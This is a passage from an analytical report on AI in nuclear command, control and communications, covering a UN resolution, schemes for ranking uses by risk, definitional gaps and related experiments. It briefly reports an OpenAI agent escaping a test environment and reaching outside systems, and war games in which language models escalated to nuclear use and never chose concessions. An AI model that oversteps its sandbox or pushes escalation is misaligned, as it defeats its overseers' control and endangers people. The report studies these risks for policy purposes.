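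The second paragraph depends on the meaning of AI because it covers only NC3 systems that integrate AI. In a January 2026 commentary for RSIS, Mennesson and Harjani define AI in terms of learning. Under that definition, a government could publish a policy that fully satisfied the second paragraph without mentioning its rule-based warning software or a rule-based retaliation system.

It is also unclear which governments the second paragraph addresses. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, "nuclear-weapon States" means the five recognised powers. India has not joined the treaty, but its delegate called it a nuclear-weapon state in the same committee, and the resolution does not make clear whether the Assembly meant to include it.

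The published policies should also affirm that systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Like the Lima sentence, this wording leaves a gap for a retaliation system that a leader switches on in advance. Zimbabwe's delegate told the committee more simply that "computer systems and AI" should never be in a position to make decisions related to launch. Adding "computer systems" would remove the need to define AI here.

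### Why states voted against it or abstained

France, the United Kingdom and the United States, the three Western nuclear powers, opposed the text. Speaking for all three after the committee vote, France gave one reason, that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI (*Explanation of vote*, 2025).

This is a fair description of the text. The preamble welcomes AI, but only for purposes connected with disarmament, such as verification. It does not mention better missile warning or safer weapons. Several states outside the nuclear group had the same complaint. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. India also abstained, saying that AI could improve NC3 and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. Australia and Switzerland also wanted more on the benefits but voted in favour.

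Protecting beneficial uses of AI is a weak reason for voting no, because the resolution doesn't prohibit any. The Assembly demanded human control over NC3 systems, and the three governments repeated their own very similar promise in the same statement. Other motives probably mattered more. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025), whose authors follow the committee for the disarmament campaign Reaching Critical Will, quotes the United States explaining its vote against a separate resolution on military AI. The United States warned of a "global governance regime" that would control the technology and American forces. RSIS suggests that the nuclear powers wanted to avoid even non-binding expectations about their conduct.

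Russia's objection is the most relevant to definitions. Its delegate called the draft premature because states had no shared understanding of AI or of human control, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Without agreed language, the delegate said, states could interpret any commitment differently. Russia also wanted the subject discussed mainly among nuclear-armed states and as part of wider talks on strategic stability.

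Russia is right that common understandings are missing, as the reading of paragraph 2 above shows. But the third paragraph calls for those understandings, and Russia voted against it along with the rest. If states must have definitions before they discuss commitments, but will not meet to write them, they will never have either. India made Russia's point more mildly, saying that the subject needed more deliberation because states lacked a common understanding of some of the concepts.

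According to RSIS, Pakistan argued that the resolution missed risks from AI and nuclear weapons beyond NC3. In an earlier submission to the United Nations on military AI, Pakistan had warned about combining AI with nuclear force posture and employment policies, meaning how a state deploys its weapons and when it would use them. Shanahan describes a risk of this kind. If AI let one state reliably track another's submarines and mobile missile launchers, the second state might fear losing its ability to retaliate and be tempted to strike first. The tracking software would not be part of an NC3 system, so even a rule covering the whole system would not apply to it.

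Pakistan also said that the text did not account for differences in how nuclear states manage their NC3 systems and how much they disclose about them. The objection has some merit, because a country with a small arsenal may depend more on secrecy to protect its weapons than the United States does, and could be harmed more by a request to publish its policies. The resolution partly addresses this by making the reporting voluntary and "without prejudice to national security".

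China's reasons are harder to establish. RSIS reports only that they resembled those of the other nuclear powers, but the Western three complained about missing benefits and Russia about missing definitions.

Some supporters were unhappy too. Egypt regretted that Mexico had given up much of the draft's original ambition in search of agreement, and that the nuclear-weapon states still did not support the draft. Switzerland wanted more detail on what human control of nuclear weapons requires.

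### What followed in 2026

The resolution brought the subject back to the First Committee in autumn 2026, in a worse political climate. The NPT review conference had ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). In the committee's debate on military AI, the European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, insisted on human control. The United States replied that the UN was not the right place to discuss military uses of "superintelligence", the White House's new name for AI, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. Press coverage of the session does not make clear whether the committee adopted a second text on NC3.

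Another group of states, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, ended its first review conference on 4 December 2026 with a declaration. The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* quotes the declaration's warning about AI and other new technologies in "nuclear command, control, communication and early warning systems". The parties called on the nuclear-armed states to ensure human control.

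The parties avoided the uncertainty in resolution 80/23 by naming early warning separately. The addition is redundant in American usage, where NC3 already includes the warning network, but it makes clear to countries that treat warning as a separate activity that satellites and radars are included. Later drafters could do the same without any disadvantage.

The declaration has little influence on the governments it addresses, however, since all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

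### Whether states could keep such a rule

An obvious objection is that no government could comply. Machines have informed nuclear decisions since the 1950s, so a rule requiring human control over everything that informs those decisions would seem to put every nuclear power in breach from the first day.

This would be true if human control meant that people had to do the work themselves, since no officer could replace an infrared satellite. A more practical reading of "control and oversight" is that a responsible person can see what an output is based on, check it against another source and set it aside. American missile warning already comes close to this, because it uses independent sensors and people confirm each alert. Both the fusion program and the launch detector could meet this standard.

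They would not pass automatically, though. If a modernised command post showed officers the launch detector's conclusion but no longer the sensor data behind it, they would have nothing to check it against. Unlike a rule about the launch decision, a whole-system rule would prohibit that design. This is probably the best argument for the wider rule, because the rule would affect what governments buy now, as they replace the old equipment.

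Verification is a more serious difficulty. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, reports that non-nuclear states worry about how hard it is to establish how much AI other countries use in their nuclear systems. Nobody can verify the Lima sentence either, but governments would have more reason to break a rule covering the whole system. The paper reprints Alice Saltini's comparison of what American, Chinese and Russian sources emphasise, in which all three discuss AI for early warning, command decisions and targeting. Governments have little wish to let a machine decide to launch, so they lose nothing by promising not to. They do want better warning and faster analysis, so they would be tempted to cheat on a rule that slowed those down, or to interpret it loosely.

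A rule can still be useful without foreign inspectors. A government that promised human control over "informing" could write the requirement into its contracts and tests, and its own auditors could check that officers still had access to the raw data. Other states would have to trust the results, as they do with every existing commitment in this field.

The objection holds for adjacent systems. Thousands of analysts could use tools like the intelligence summariser, and no one could check every sentence that might eventually reach a nuclear adviser. Shanahan asks only for disclosure here, which is far more realistic than control. But as language models become ordinary office tools, nearly every assessment will carry a note that AI helped to write it, and readers will learn almost nothing from the note. To be useful, it would have to record what the model did, such as translating a source,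 condensing forty reports or estimating an enemy's intentions.

The people applying the rule would also need different standards for different systems. Officers already confirm each missile alert before it reaches the president. If the same rule required every analyst to verify every summary to that standard, most would ignore it, which would make it harder to enforce in the warning centre.

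## The case for sorting uses by function and risk

A missile alert and a summary of intelligence reports need different checks, so some experts would write different rules for them. They consider both "AI" and "NC3" too broad to regulate. For each use, they would ask what the software does, how soon someone must act on its output, and whether a person can check that output first.

Wolfsthal's main argument for this approach, in a paper for the 2025 workshop of the Federation of American Scientists, is that it helps people agree. Experts' opinions about AI in nuclear forces tend to follow their existing opinions about nuclear weapons, and Wolfsthal calls the resulting debates "theological". The debates become more constructive when experts discuss a particular application. Someone who distrusts automation in general may not mind software that predicts when a missile part will fail. Wolfsthal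 would start with the uses that nearly every informed observer finds unacceptable, instead of grading every component of the network.

The method predates ChatGPT. In 2021 Hruby, a fellow at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, weighed the benefits and risks of each function that AI could perform in NC3 and in autonomous nuclear weapons.

### How participants ranked the uses

At the 2025 workshop, participants divided the American network into "nodes" where the armed forces could add AI, and discussed how risky each would be. The network has more than 200 programmes, too many to cover in a day, so they spent most of their time on the riskiest areas. The workshop's findings summarise a discussion among thirty people, without scores or votes.

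Participants rated maintenance and force management among the least risky uses. They also considered early warning lower risk, but their example was rule-based software that merges several streams of data. They ranked planning, targeting and decision support as riskier, although they discussed targeting less. Planning software would need a lot of data about both sides' forces, the terrain and likely threats, and participants wanted that data to come from observation, not theory. Within decision support, they worried most about tools that predict an adversary's behaviour or estimate how much the adversary thinks the United States knows.

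They concluded that, in general, AI helps most when the stakes are low, success is easy to measure, real data exist and people can oversee the results. The parts forecaster meets all of these conditions. If it predicts that a valve will fail within a month, an engineer has time to remove and inspect the valve, but there is no similar way to check a prediction that an enemy will back down.

The time available to make a decision matters as much as having a person present. According to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), American Patriot missile batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 even though human operators were in the loop.

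The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a February 2026 meeting where more than 60 people sorted AI uses into eight categories: the five functions of NC3, plus weapons research, communications and maintenance. Participants thought weapons research might be among the less risky categories and that decision support could carry extreme risks. They advised analysts to identify the function, the system and the human role before judging risk.

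The two meetings seem to disagree about early warning. Participants in 2026 warned that using AI to merge data from warning sensors might increase the risk of an accidental error, but the 2025 group had rated a similar task as lower risk, probably because it had existing rule-based software in mind. If so, a rule-based program that merges sensor data would rank low, but a trained model doing the same job could rank much higher. Policymakers who sort uses by function therefore still need to specify which kind of AI a rule covers.

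### Why early warning moves up and down the rankings

Other organisations sort the same functions differently. At a workshop held by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, experts listed early-warning image processing and decision support among the "areas of opportunity" for AI in NC3 (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, 2023). In the institute's 2025 primer, Saltini and colleagues expect warning and decision support to be the main roles for AI, with targeting second. They think software that combines readings from many sensors could reduce false alarms.

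*AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023), published by the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, instead sorts mainly by type of model. Saltini describes rule-based systems as already in service and fairly predictable, and large language models as exceptionally risky because they are opaque and unreliable. She proposes that the five recognised nuclear powers quickly agree a moratorium on high-risk models, using a scoring system to identify them. Governments would have to rescore the models as they improved.

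Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, added two factors to the type of model: whether the model sits inside NC3 or next to it, and how much human control and backup surrounds it. Early warning therefore has no fixed risk ranking. An opaque image model that nobody verifies would be high risk in a warning system, but the same model could be beneficial if engineers had largely dealt with its false outputs and vulnerability to hacking, and if it worked alongside other systems.

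| Use | Federation of American Scientists | Wehsener and colleagues | Saltini, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Lower risk, with likely benefits | Not listed | Not ranked |
| Early warning | Lower risk if rule-based (2025); AI fusion might add errors (2026) | Opportunity | High risk if unchecked; possibly beneficial with backups |
| Planning and targeting | Higher risk | Opportunity | Not ranked separately |
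| Decision support | Higher risk (2025); possibly extreme (2026) | Opportunity | Risky because operators may not know why the model recommends an action |
| Training and war games | Promising, but with poorly understood risks | Not listed | Potentially beneficial |

The columns answer different questions. An "opportunity" is a use that could improve performance, and it can still be dangerous. Wehsener and colleagues themselves warn that analysts and policymakers often see only a system's output, not the data behind it, and that this is a bigger problem in decision support. Saltini also co-wrote the institute's 2025 primer, so the same expert describes early warning as both a leading use of AI and a potentially high-risk one.

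The strongest argument against using AI to merge warning data comes from the false alarm of November 1979. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, thinks an AI system deciding from all the sensor data whether an attack was under way would almost certainly have been fooled. The alarm came from exercise data, and a realistic exercise contains the data that a real attack would produce, so someone had to look beyond the data to see that the warning was false.

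Lin's argument depends on which data the AI receives. A model given the raw sensor feeds that officers read in 1979 might have found the mistake, but one given the contaminated warning picture would not have. Two systems with the same function could therefore carry very different risks.

The episode also complicates the table's last row. Saltini suggests that a model's false outputs could even help in war games, because they would give officers scenarios nobody expected. But the 1979 alarm began as an exercise, so this use is low risk only if exercise data cannot reach the live warning system.

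### Lin's six conditions

Lin points out that computers are everywhere in a nuclear force, so AI could be too. Nobody objects to a word processor that completes a typist's sentence, and no serious proposal would let a computer decide to launch. For the uses in between, Lin lists six conditions that make an application less risky: mistakes have minor consequences, civilian companies are developing something similar, people have time to review the output, the output can be checked against known facts, the rest of the system can work without the AI, and an independent safeguard can prevent the worst result of a failure.

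Lin does not score particular systems, but the conditions are easy to apply to the five test systems.

| Condition | Fusion program | Launch detector | Intelligence summariser | Parts forecaster | Retaliation system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor consequences | No | No | Sometimes | Usually | No |
| Civilian equivalent | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time for review | Minutes | Minutes | Usually | Yes | No |
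| Clear ground truth | Partly | For launches, not for attacks | Partly | Yes | No |
| Rest works without it | If officers keep the raw data | If older alarms stay in service | Yes | Yes | No |
| Independent safeguard | Yes, human checks | Yes, a second sensor | Only if someone reads the sources | Yes, inspections | None once missiles fly |

Few people would dispute that the parts forecaster does well on every condition and the retaliation system on none. The other three are harder to rank. The summariser seems safer than the launch detector on most conditions, but its errors are the least likely to be independently checked.

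Lin calls the conditions "incommensurate", meaning that they cannot be measured on a common scale, and suggests judging how many are present. Counting them still gives each the same weight, but having a civilian equivalent can hardly matter as much as having a safeguard against accidental launch. Making some conditions compulsory would be better. A government could require an independent safeguard for anything in the warning chain and use the other conditions to decide how much testing a system needs.

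How risky a use is also depends on a country's nuclear posture. The launch detector would be more dangerous in a state that might launch on warning than in one that planned to wait for an explosion. Horowitz (2026) makes the related argument that the more confident a state is that it could retaliate after an attack, the less likely it is to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation. The states with the most reason to accept a strict ranking may therefore be the least willing to, and a ranking by American experts may not suit them anyway.

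### A ceiling on accidental launches

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose that governments set a maximum yearly probability of accidental nuclear launch, such as one in ten million, and choose whatever mixture of people, old software and AI stays below it. The limit applies to the outcome, whether a command post uses floppy disks or the latest AI models, so governments would not need to rank uses or define AI and NC3 precisely.

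The idea of sorting uses by function and risk comes from the safety rules for nuclear power stations. American regulators originally told operators which safety features to install, without calculating how likely any particular accident was. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 began to estimate those probabilities, and the method spread after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. By 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a benchmark that the chance of a large release of radioactive material should be less than one in a million per year of a reactor's operation. The commission uses a parachute to explain rules that set a result and leave the method open. The parachute must open above 5,000 feet, but the skydiver can choose a ripcord or an automatic device.

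The calculation uses an event tree, a diagram that starts with a failure and branches at each safeguard that might stop it. Saltini and Pan start theirs with a model generating false threat data. A backup system may correct the error, or officers may find it when they check the sensors. If neither safeguard works, the false threat becomes the basis for a strike recommendation.

As an invented example, suppose the model falsely reports a missile once a year. Backups and officers each miss the error one time in a hundred, and leaders act on it one time in a thousand. The yearly probability of an accidental launch is then 1 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/1,000, or one in ten million, exactly at the ceiling. An analyst would then add the probabilities for other starting points, such as a hacked sensor. If the total exceeded the ceiling, designers would have to remove a risky use or strengthen a safeguard.

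This multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. If the officers rely on the same data as the backup system, they might miss half of the errors that it misses. The result would then be one in 200,000, fifty times the ceiling. Saltini and colleagues describe warning, decision support and targeting as tightly coupled, with each passing its results to the next, so independence is a risky assumption. Unlike a ranking that considers each use separately, an event tree can include such connections, but only those the analyst knows about. A narrow boundary around the system may also hide a shared cause of failure.

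A bigger problem is that nobody can measure such a small probability by waiting to see what happens. If an event has not occurred in N years, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its yearly probability is below about 3/N. About 80 years without an accidental nuclear launch therefore puts the yearly risk below roughly 4 per cent, assuming it stayed constant. Confirming a yearly risk below one in ten million would take about 30 million years without an accidental launch.

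Reactor regulators have the same difficulty, so they estimate the risk of a meltdown by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. A military could test a launch detector on millions of recorded and simulated signals. But unlike a pump, the detector has enemies looking for an input that will make it fail. And, as AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out, there is no data from real nuclear wars, so simulated attacks are only as realistic as their designers make them.

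Saltini and Pan acknowledge much of this. The technique handles human behaviour and organisational culture poorly, which is why reactor regulators still require some specific features and several layers of backup. Governments might also find that they cannot calculate the risk with confidence, or that the lowest risk they can achieve is still too high. Saltini and Pan think the attempt would be worthwhile even then, because it would show that promises of human control are inadequate. This is slightly overstated, because a failed calculation would show that nobody knows how much those promises reduce the risk. That is a good reason for more research, but it does not prove that the promises don't work.

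Saltini and Pan also suggest a broader goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use. This comparison is easier to make than an absolute estimate of risk, and engineers could partly test it by running the old and new warning systems on the same signals and counting the errors. The goal and the ceiling can conflict, however. If an existing system carried a yearly risk of one in 10,000 and an AI upgrade halved it, the upgrade would meet the goal, but its risk would still be 500 times the ceiling. Banning the upgrade on those grounds would leave the country with the more dangerous system.

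The ceiling also covers only the "never" half of "always/never", so a network that could not launch anything would meet it. Commanders would want a second limit, on the probability that a genuine order fails to arrive, and a safeguard that helps meet one limit could make the other harder to meet.

If the ceiling were an international commitment, states would have to trust each other to keep it. Saltini and Pan argue that rules about which AI a state may use are very hard to verify, but other states could not check a secret probability calculation either. Lin doubts that even highly intrusive inspections could verify limits on military AI, because a government can easily disguise what its code does. He expects more from states restraining their own systems. The ceiling would therefore probably work best as a domestic design standard.

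### Where one function ends and another begins

Categories of use need boundaries too. The Federation of American Scientists lists "imagery triage", in which software picks out satellite images for analysts to review, among the safer early uses. But if the software is looking for missile launchers, it determines which possible threats people see, which is situation monitoring. Planning and decision support also overlap, because a strike plan that officers draft in peacetime may become one of the president's options in a crisis.

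Lin's condition about time for review helps to separate some of these cases, because planners have time to check a model's suggestions when they choose targets in advance but not during an attack. The condition helps less with the conservative Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, which recommends that the Pentagon use language models to understand how a conflict might escalate. This is close to the adversary prediction that worried participants in the 2025 workshop. In a peacetime study, analysts would have time to challenge the output but still no facts to check it against. The proposal's defenders could reply that human strategists have never had those facts either. Using language models this way seems reasonable for generating questions, but much less so for estimating probabilities that a president might rely on.

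People also put tools to new uses after classifying them. The Federation calls this function creep, and wants "firebreaks" that require new tests and authorisation before a support tool moves to a more sensitive function. After an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and reached outside systems, the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* called for layered barriers that keep AI tools away from data and functions outside their authorised role. Technical barriers could keep the intelligence summariser out of nuclear planning files, but they would not stop an analyst from copying one of its paragraphs into a nuclear briefing, so governments would also need procedures.

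A good reason to sort uses by function and risk is that boundary disputes do less damage than under a single definition. If a rule covers only "AI in NC3", a system that falls just outside the definition of either term is exempt. Under a graded scheme, an official who puts a launch detector one level too low still has to test it, though less strictly.

### The missing American measures

The scheme also needs someone to grade uses by agreed measures. Participants in the 2025 workshop knew of no American process or metrics for judging proposals to add AI to NC3. Futurism reported that Wolfsthal later told Politico there was no standing Pentagon guidance on the question "as far as we can tell". Secret guidance may exist, but the workshop participants included people from the executive branch and Congress.

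A year later, the Federation concluded that testing still lagged behind the development of new uses. Participants described AI models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, so a general certificate would be a poor guide to performance in a warning centre. The Federation recommends separate tests for each nuclear use, covering false alarms, deliberate manipulation, gradual changes in performance, and how well people and the model work together.

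Testing the people who use these systems matters because their reactions are hard to predict. In a tabletop exercise, Wehsener and colleagues found that players trusted human advisers more than AI tools, although most of the concern is about automation bias. A model could fail as badly in a crisis if officers ignore it as if they follow it too readily.

The military is adopting AI before these measures are in place. According to the 2026 War on the Rocks interview, military planning and intelligence analysis are among the Pentagon's main uses of AI, and it has used AI to support both in operations in Iran. Those uses are conventional, and the experts ranked nuclear ones, but officers used to such tools may well expect them in nuclear planning too.

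The Federation of American Scientists also recommends comparing each AI proposal with changes that involve no AI. Lin's discussion of nuclear posture suggests one such change, giving up missiles in fixed silos. A country without them would not need to launch on warning, so a mistaken alert would put less pressure on its leader. Lin does not recommend this, and there are military arguments for keeping the silos, but an assessment that compared only AI products would leave the option out.

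## How unclear definitions distort risk assessment

People need to know which uses of AI exist in nuclear forces before they can test them or compare them with other changes. Specialists writing in 2025 gave answers that appear to contradict each other, mostly but not entirely because they used terms differently.

### Three statements from 2025

In September 2025, Mishra and Reiner wrote for the Institute for Security and Technology that automation and AI had been "integral to nuclear weapons systems and operations for decades". Participants at the Federation of American Scientists workshop thought AI, mostly rule-based software, was already in parts of NC3, while Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate it directly. A reader of all three could conclude that AI is used throughout NC3, for a few tasks, or not at all.

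The statements are about different things. Mishra and Reiner include automation along with AI, and "nuclear weapons systems and operations" is broader than NC3. Shanahan's claim is about what governments intend, not what they have installed. The word "directly" also excludes adjacent systems, where Shanahan considers integration "all but certain".

Whether missile warning software counts as AI depends on the term a source uses. Mishra and Reiner call it "rule-based AI". Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, refers to "semi-automated technologies". Hays calls it automation and traces it to the beginnings of the American network. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a radar chain from the 1950s, used automatic processing to pick possible missiles out of cluttered signals because operators could not do it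 unaided. By the 1970s, satellites were recognising missile plumes by their infrared signature, which Hays considers a precursor of pattern recognition.

The disagreement shrinks if a reader replaces "AI" with a description of the software.

| Claim about the American network | Mishra and Reiner | Federation of American Scientists | Shanahan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten rules process warning data | Yes | Yes | Not discussed |
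| Trained models already do some of the work | Yes, in sensor fusion and maintenance | The military is probably exploring it | No evidence of plans to integrate them directly |
| Generative AI already does some of the work | No, only narrow systems | Unclear whether the military is considering it | No evidence of such plans, but its output could reach nuclear planners from outside |

Only the row on trained models contains a clear disagreement about facts, and that disagreement depends heavily on Pathfinder, NORAD's tool for fusing sensor data. Mishra and Reiner list Pathfinder as machine learning and cite a press report from March 2021. If they are right, and if Pathfinder counts as NC3, a trained system was working in the warning network more than four years before Shanahan's article. Shanahan could reply that Pathfinder serves NORAD's wider air defence mission and is only adjacent to NC3,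 which would make the dispute about definitions again.

There is also some evidence about intentions. Hays quotes Gen. Cotton's 2025 Senate testimony, in which Cotton saw opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". That is hard to reconcile with having no intention to integrate AI, though the need to bridge a gap implies that little was in place. Hays's own claim, that the United States has made no explicit decision to put AI into the "critical decision nodes" of NC3, is narrower than Shanahan's and easier to defend.

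Statements from 2026 have not settled the matter. Defense Daily's *STRATCOM* reports that Adm. Richard Correll, Cotton's successor, said in August that the Pentagon was modernising NC3 and integrating AI. It lists these as separate efforts and leaves unclear whether the AI is going into NC3. Correll also told DefenseScoop that his staff increasingly used AI to speed up planning for routing and managing military assets. The interview appears in Spanish in Formosa Deportiva's *Comandos de combate generando planes de guerra más rápido y antes*. Planning is one of the five nuclear functions, but much of the interview was about transport.

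The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* draws on contracts and government documents to argue that AI is coming to the nuclear arsenal through "left of launch" operations, which aim to predict an enemy's launch and disable the weapons before they fire. Predicting a launch would count as situation monitoring, a nuclear function, but software that helps disable the missiles might count as missile defence and so fall outside NC3. By contrast, Scharre and Depp told War on the Rocks in 2026 that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon.

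Different definitions explain most of the gap between the 2025 statements. The main remaining factual question is how many trained models already handle nuclear warning data, and nobody has published an answer.

### Which safety record applies

The definition of AI also changes the safety record that an assessor starts from. If rule-based software counts as AI, nuclear warning systems have used AI for about 70 years, and its record includes the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983. If only trained models count, AI caused none of those alarms, but its record may be only a few years long.

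The record of avoiding accidental launches and the record of false alarms can both mislead. An official could truthfully say that AI has been part of NC3 for decades without causing an accidental launch, and say so to reassure Congress about a language model. But that record comes from handwritten rules, which fail in different ways from language models. The method that put the yearly risk of accidental launch below roughly 4 per cent after 80 years would put it below about 45 per cent after only five, so a five-year record provides almost no information about the risk. Someone who wanted to keep trained models out could be just as selective and cite the 1980 alarm, although a faulty chip caused it.

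Strict definitions of autonomous weapons cause a different problem by making risk assessments too narrow. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) objects to thresholds such as "full autonomy". One influential definition covers only systems that can expand their own abilities beyond human expectations without any human intervention. Such thresholds exclude most of the weapons already in service, so an assessment that applied them would cover very little.

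### A failure that two sensors share

A definition of NC3 can also hide a component that matters. The following numbers are invented to show how.

Suppose a warning centre has two sensors, a satellite and a radar, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a false alarm on a given day. If the false alarms are independent, the chance of both happening on the same day is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

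Now suppose that both feeds pass through one AI model on the way to the warning centre, perhaps to remove noise. The model fails on one day in 10,000, and when it does, it makes both feeds show an attack. The chance of a double false alarm is then the chance that the model fails, plus the chance that it works but both sensors happen to fail:

1/10,000 + (9,999/10,000 × 1/1,000,000) ≈ 1.01/10,000

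That is about 100 times higher than before, although the model is ten times more reliable than either sensor.

Testing each sensor separately would hardly reveal the change, because each one's false alarm rate rises only from 10 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000, which a tester could easily dismiss as chance. Even if the model removed nine in ten of the sensors' own false alarms, so that each feed gave about a fifth as many false alarms as before, a double false alarm would still be about 100 times more likely than without the model.

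| Arrangement | False alarm from one sensor | False alarm from both |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sensors | 10 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Shared model added | About 11 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Shared model that also removes nine in ten sensor errors | About 2 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |

The officers on duty would also put too much trust in agreement between the sensors. If the sensors are independent, when one gives a false alarm, the chance that the other does too is 1 in 1,000. With the shared model in the table's second row, the chance is about 1 in 11. An officer trained on the old system would still treat a second alarm as strong confirmation, although it would now be much weaker evidence.

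The example assumes the worst kind of failure. A real model might instead blank the screen or produce obvious nonsense, which officers would notice. If only one failure in ten looked like an attack, a double false alarm would be about 11 times more likely than with independent sensors, not 100 times. People would still have a chance to catch the error, as they did in 1979, provided they could see data that had not passed through the model.

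An assessor might overlook an AI model that processes warning data if it belongs to a contractor's data service on a conventional network and is missing from the official NC3 list. The assessor might examine two certified sensors, find that they use different physics, and report a risk of one in a million. Everything in the report about the listed equipment would be correct, but the risk estimate would not account for the model. A functional definition of NC3 would include the model because it processes warning data, and a definition based on influence would also include it.

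A definition of AI can just as easily cause an assessor to miss the component. The arithmetic would be the same if the shared program used handwritten rules, but an assessor looking only for trained models would skip it. A test based on behaviour might not help either. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose closer oversight for systems that need machine learning to function and that contribute to decisions about lethal force. A noise filter would meet the first condition if it was a trained model, but its owner could plausibly deny that it met the second. Hays's list of low-risk uses includes routine monitoring of early-warning sensors. The low-risk label seems right for a tool that reports a fault to an engineer, but not for one that corrects the data from both sensors.

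Tracing the data from each sensor to the officer's screen would be a safer way to find what the two paths share, whatever anyone calls it. Hays advises building systems in which one component's failure does not spread to the rest, which requires knowing about these shared parts. Meeting that standard with a shared model would be difficult. Even a model that failed only once in a million days would double the chance of false alarms on both paths at once. Engineers would need about three million realistic test days without a failure to be 95 per cent confident of that failure rate.

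### Two experiments that study different machines

Research on AI and nuclear weapons has a similar problem, because experiments on very different systems share a label.

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether an automated launch system makes a nuclear threat more convincing. They ran survey experiments on 800 members of the British public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 members of Parliament in October 2024. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. They then read an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning. In one version Putin kept control of the decision, and in the other Russia's AI systems would launch automatically as soon as early warning detected a NATO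 attack. Each member of the public saw one version, while the MPs saw both.

The table shows how answers changed when the threat was automated.

| Measure | Public, 2023 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | 0.6 points higher, not statistically significant |
| Willingness to defy the threat | 20 per cent strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9 per cent | About 9 points fewer supported defying it |
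| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | 1.6 points higher, not statistically significant |

The 2024 public sample again found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in willingness to defy the threat was not statistically significant. The researchers had softened the wording by removing a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision.

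These results show how people react to a rival's automated launch system, not how often such a system would fail, because the researchers did not run any AI. The machine in the scenario would launch on a fixed condition, much like the retaliation system, and would not need machine learning. The study had no version describing the same trigger without the words "artificial intelligence", so it cannot separate the effect of automation from the effect of the name.

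Schwartz and Horowitz conclude that their findings validate fears about integrating AI into NC3, although they leave early warning and targeting to later research. They also write that China has committed to limiting AI and automation in NC3, but the Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In both cases, the broad term "NC3" extends a finding or a promise about launch to the whole network.

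In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 crisis games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at once. The program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and only the side whose action was replaced knew.

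At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the accident rule caused the other two cases by escalating GPT-5.2's moves.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with, but an assessor who tested the model only in games without deadlines would have got a badly misleading result.

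The games' rules gave territory to whichever side escalated further, and a large enough lead in territory won, so the 95 per cent figure does not estimate what a language model would advise a president to do. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently. Developers have since replaced all three models tested. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne ran every game in English, and tests whether other languages strengthen a model's restraint.

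Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The experiment is relevant to war games, to software that predicts an adversary's behaviour and, less directly, to tools that advise leaders. It is more relevant to the intelligence summariser than to the other test systems, but condensing reports is a very different task from playing a head of state.

Neither experiment provides much evidence about the fusion program, the launch detector or the parts forecaster, so both leave out early warning, where the Federation's participants thought AI was already in use. Citing both studies as evidence that "AI in NC3" is dangerous would combine British opinions about a Russian launch machine with chatbots' moves in a game, and neither study shows how often a trained launch detector raises a false alarm.

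### What rivals assume

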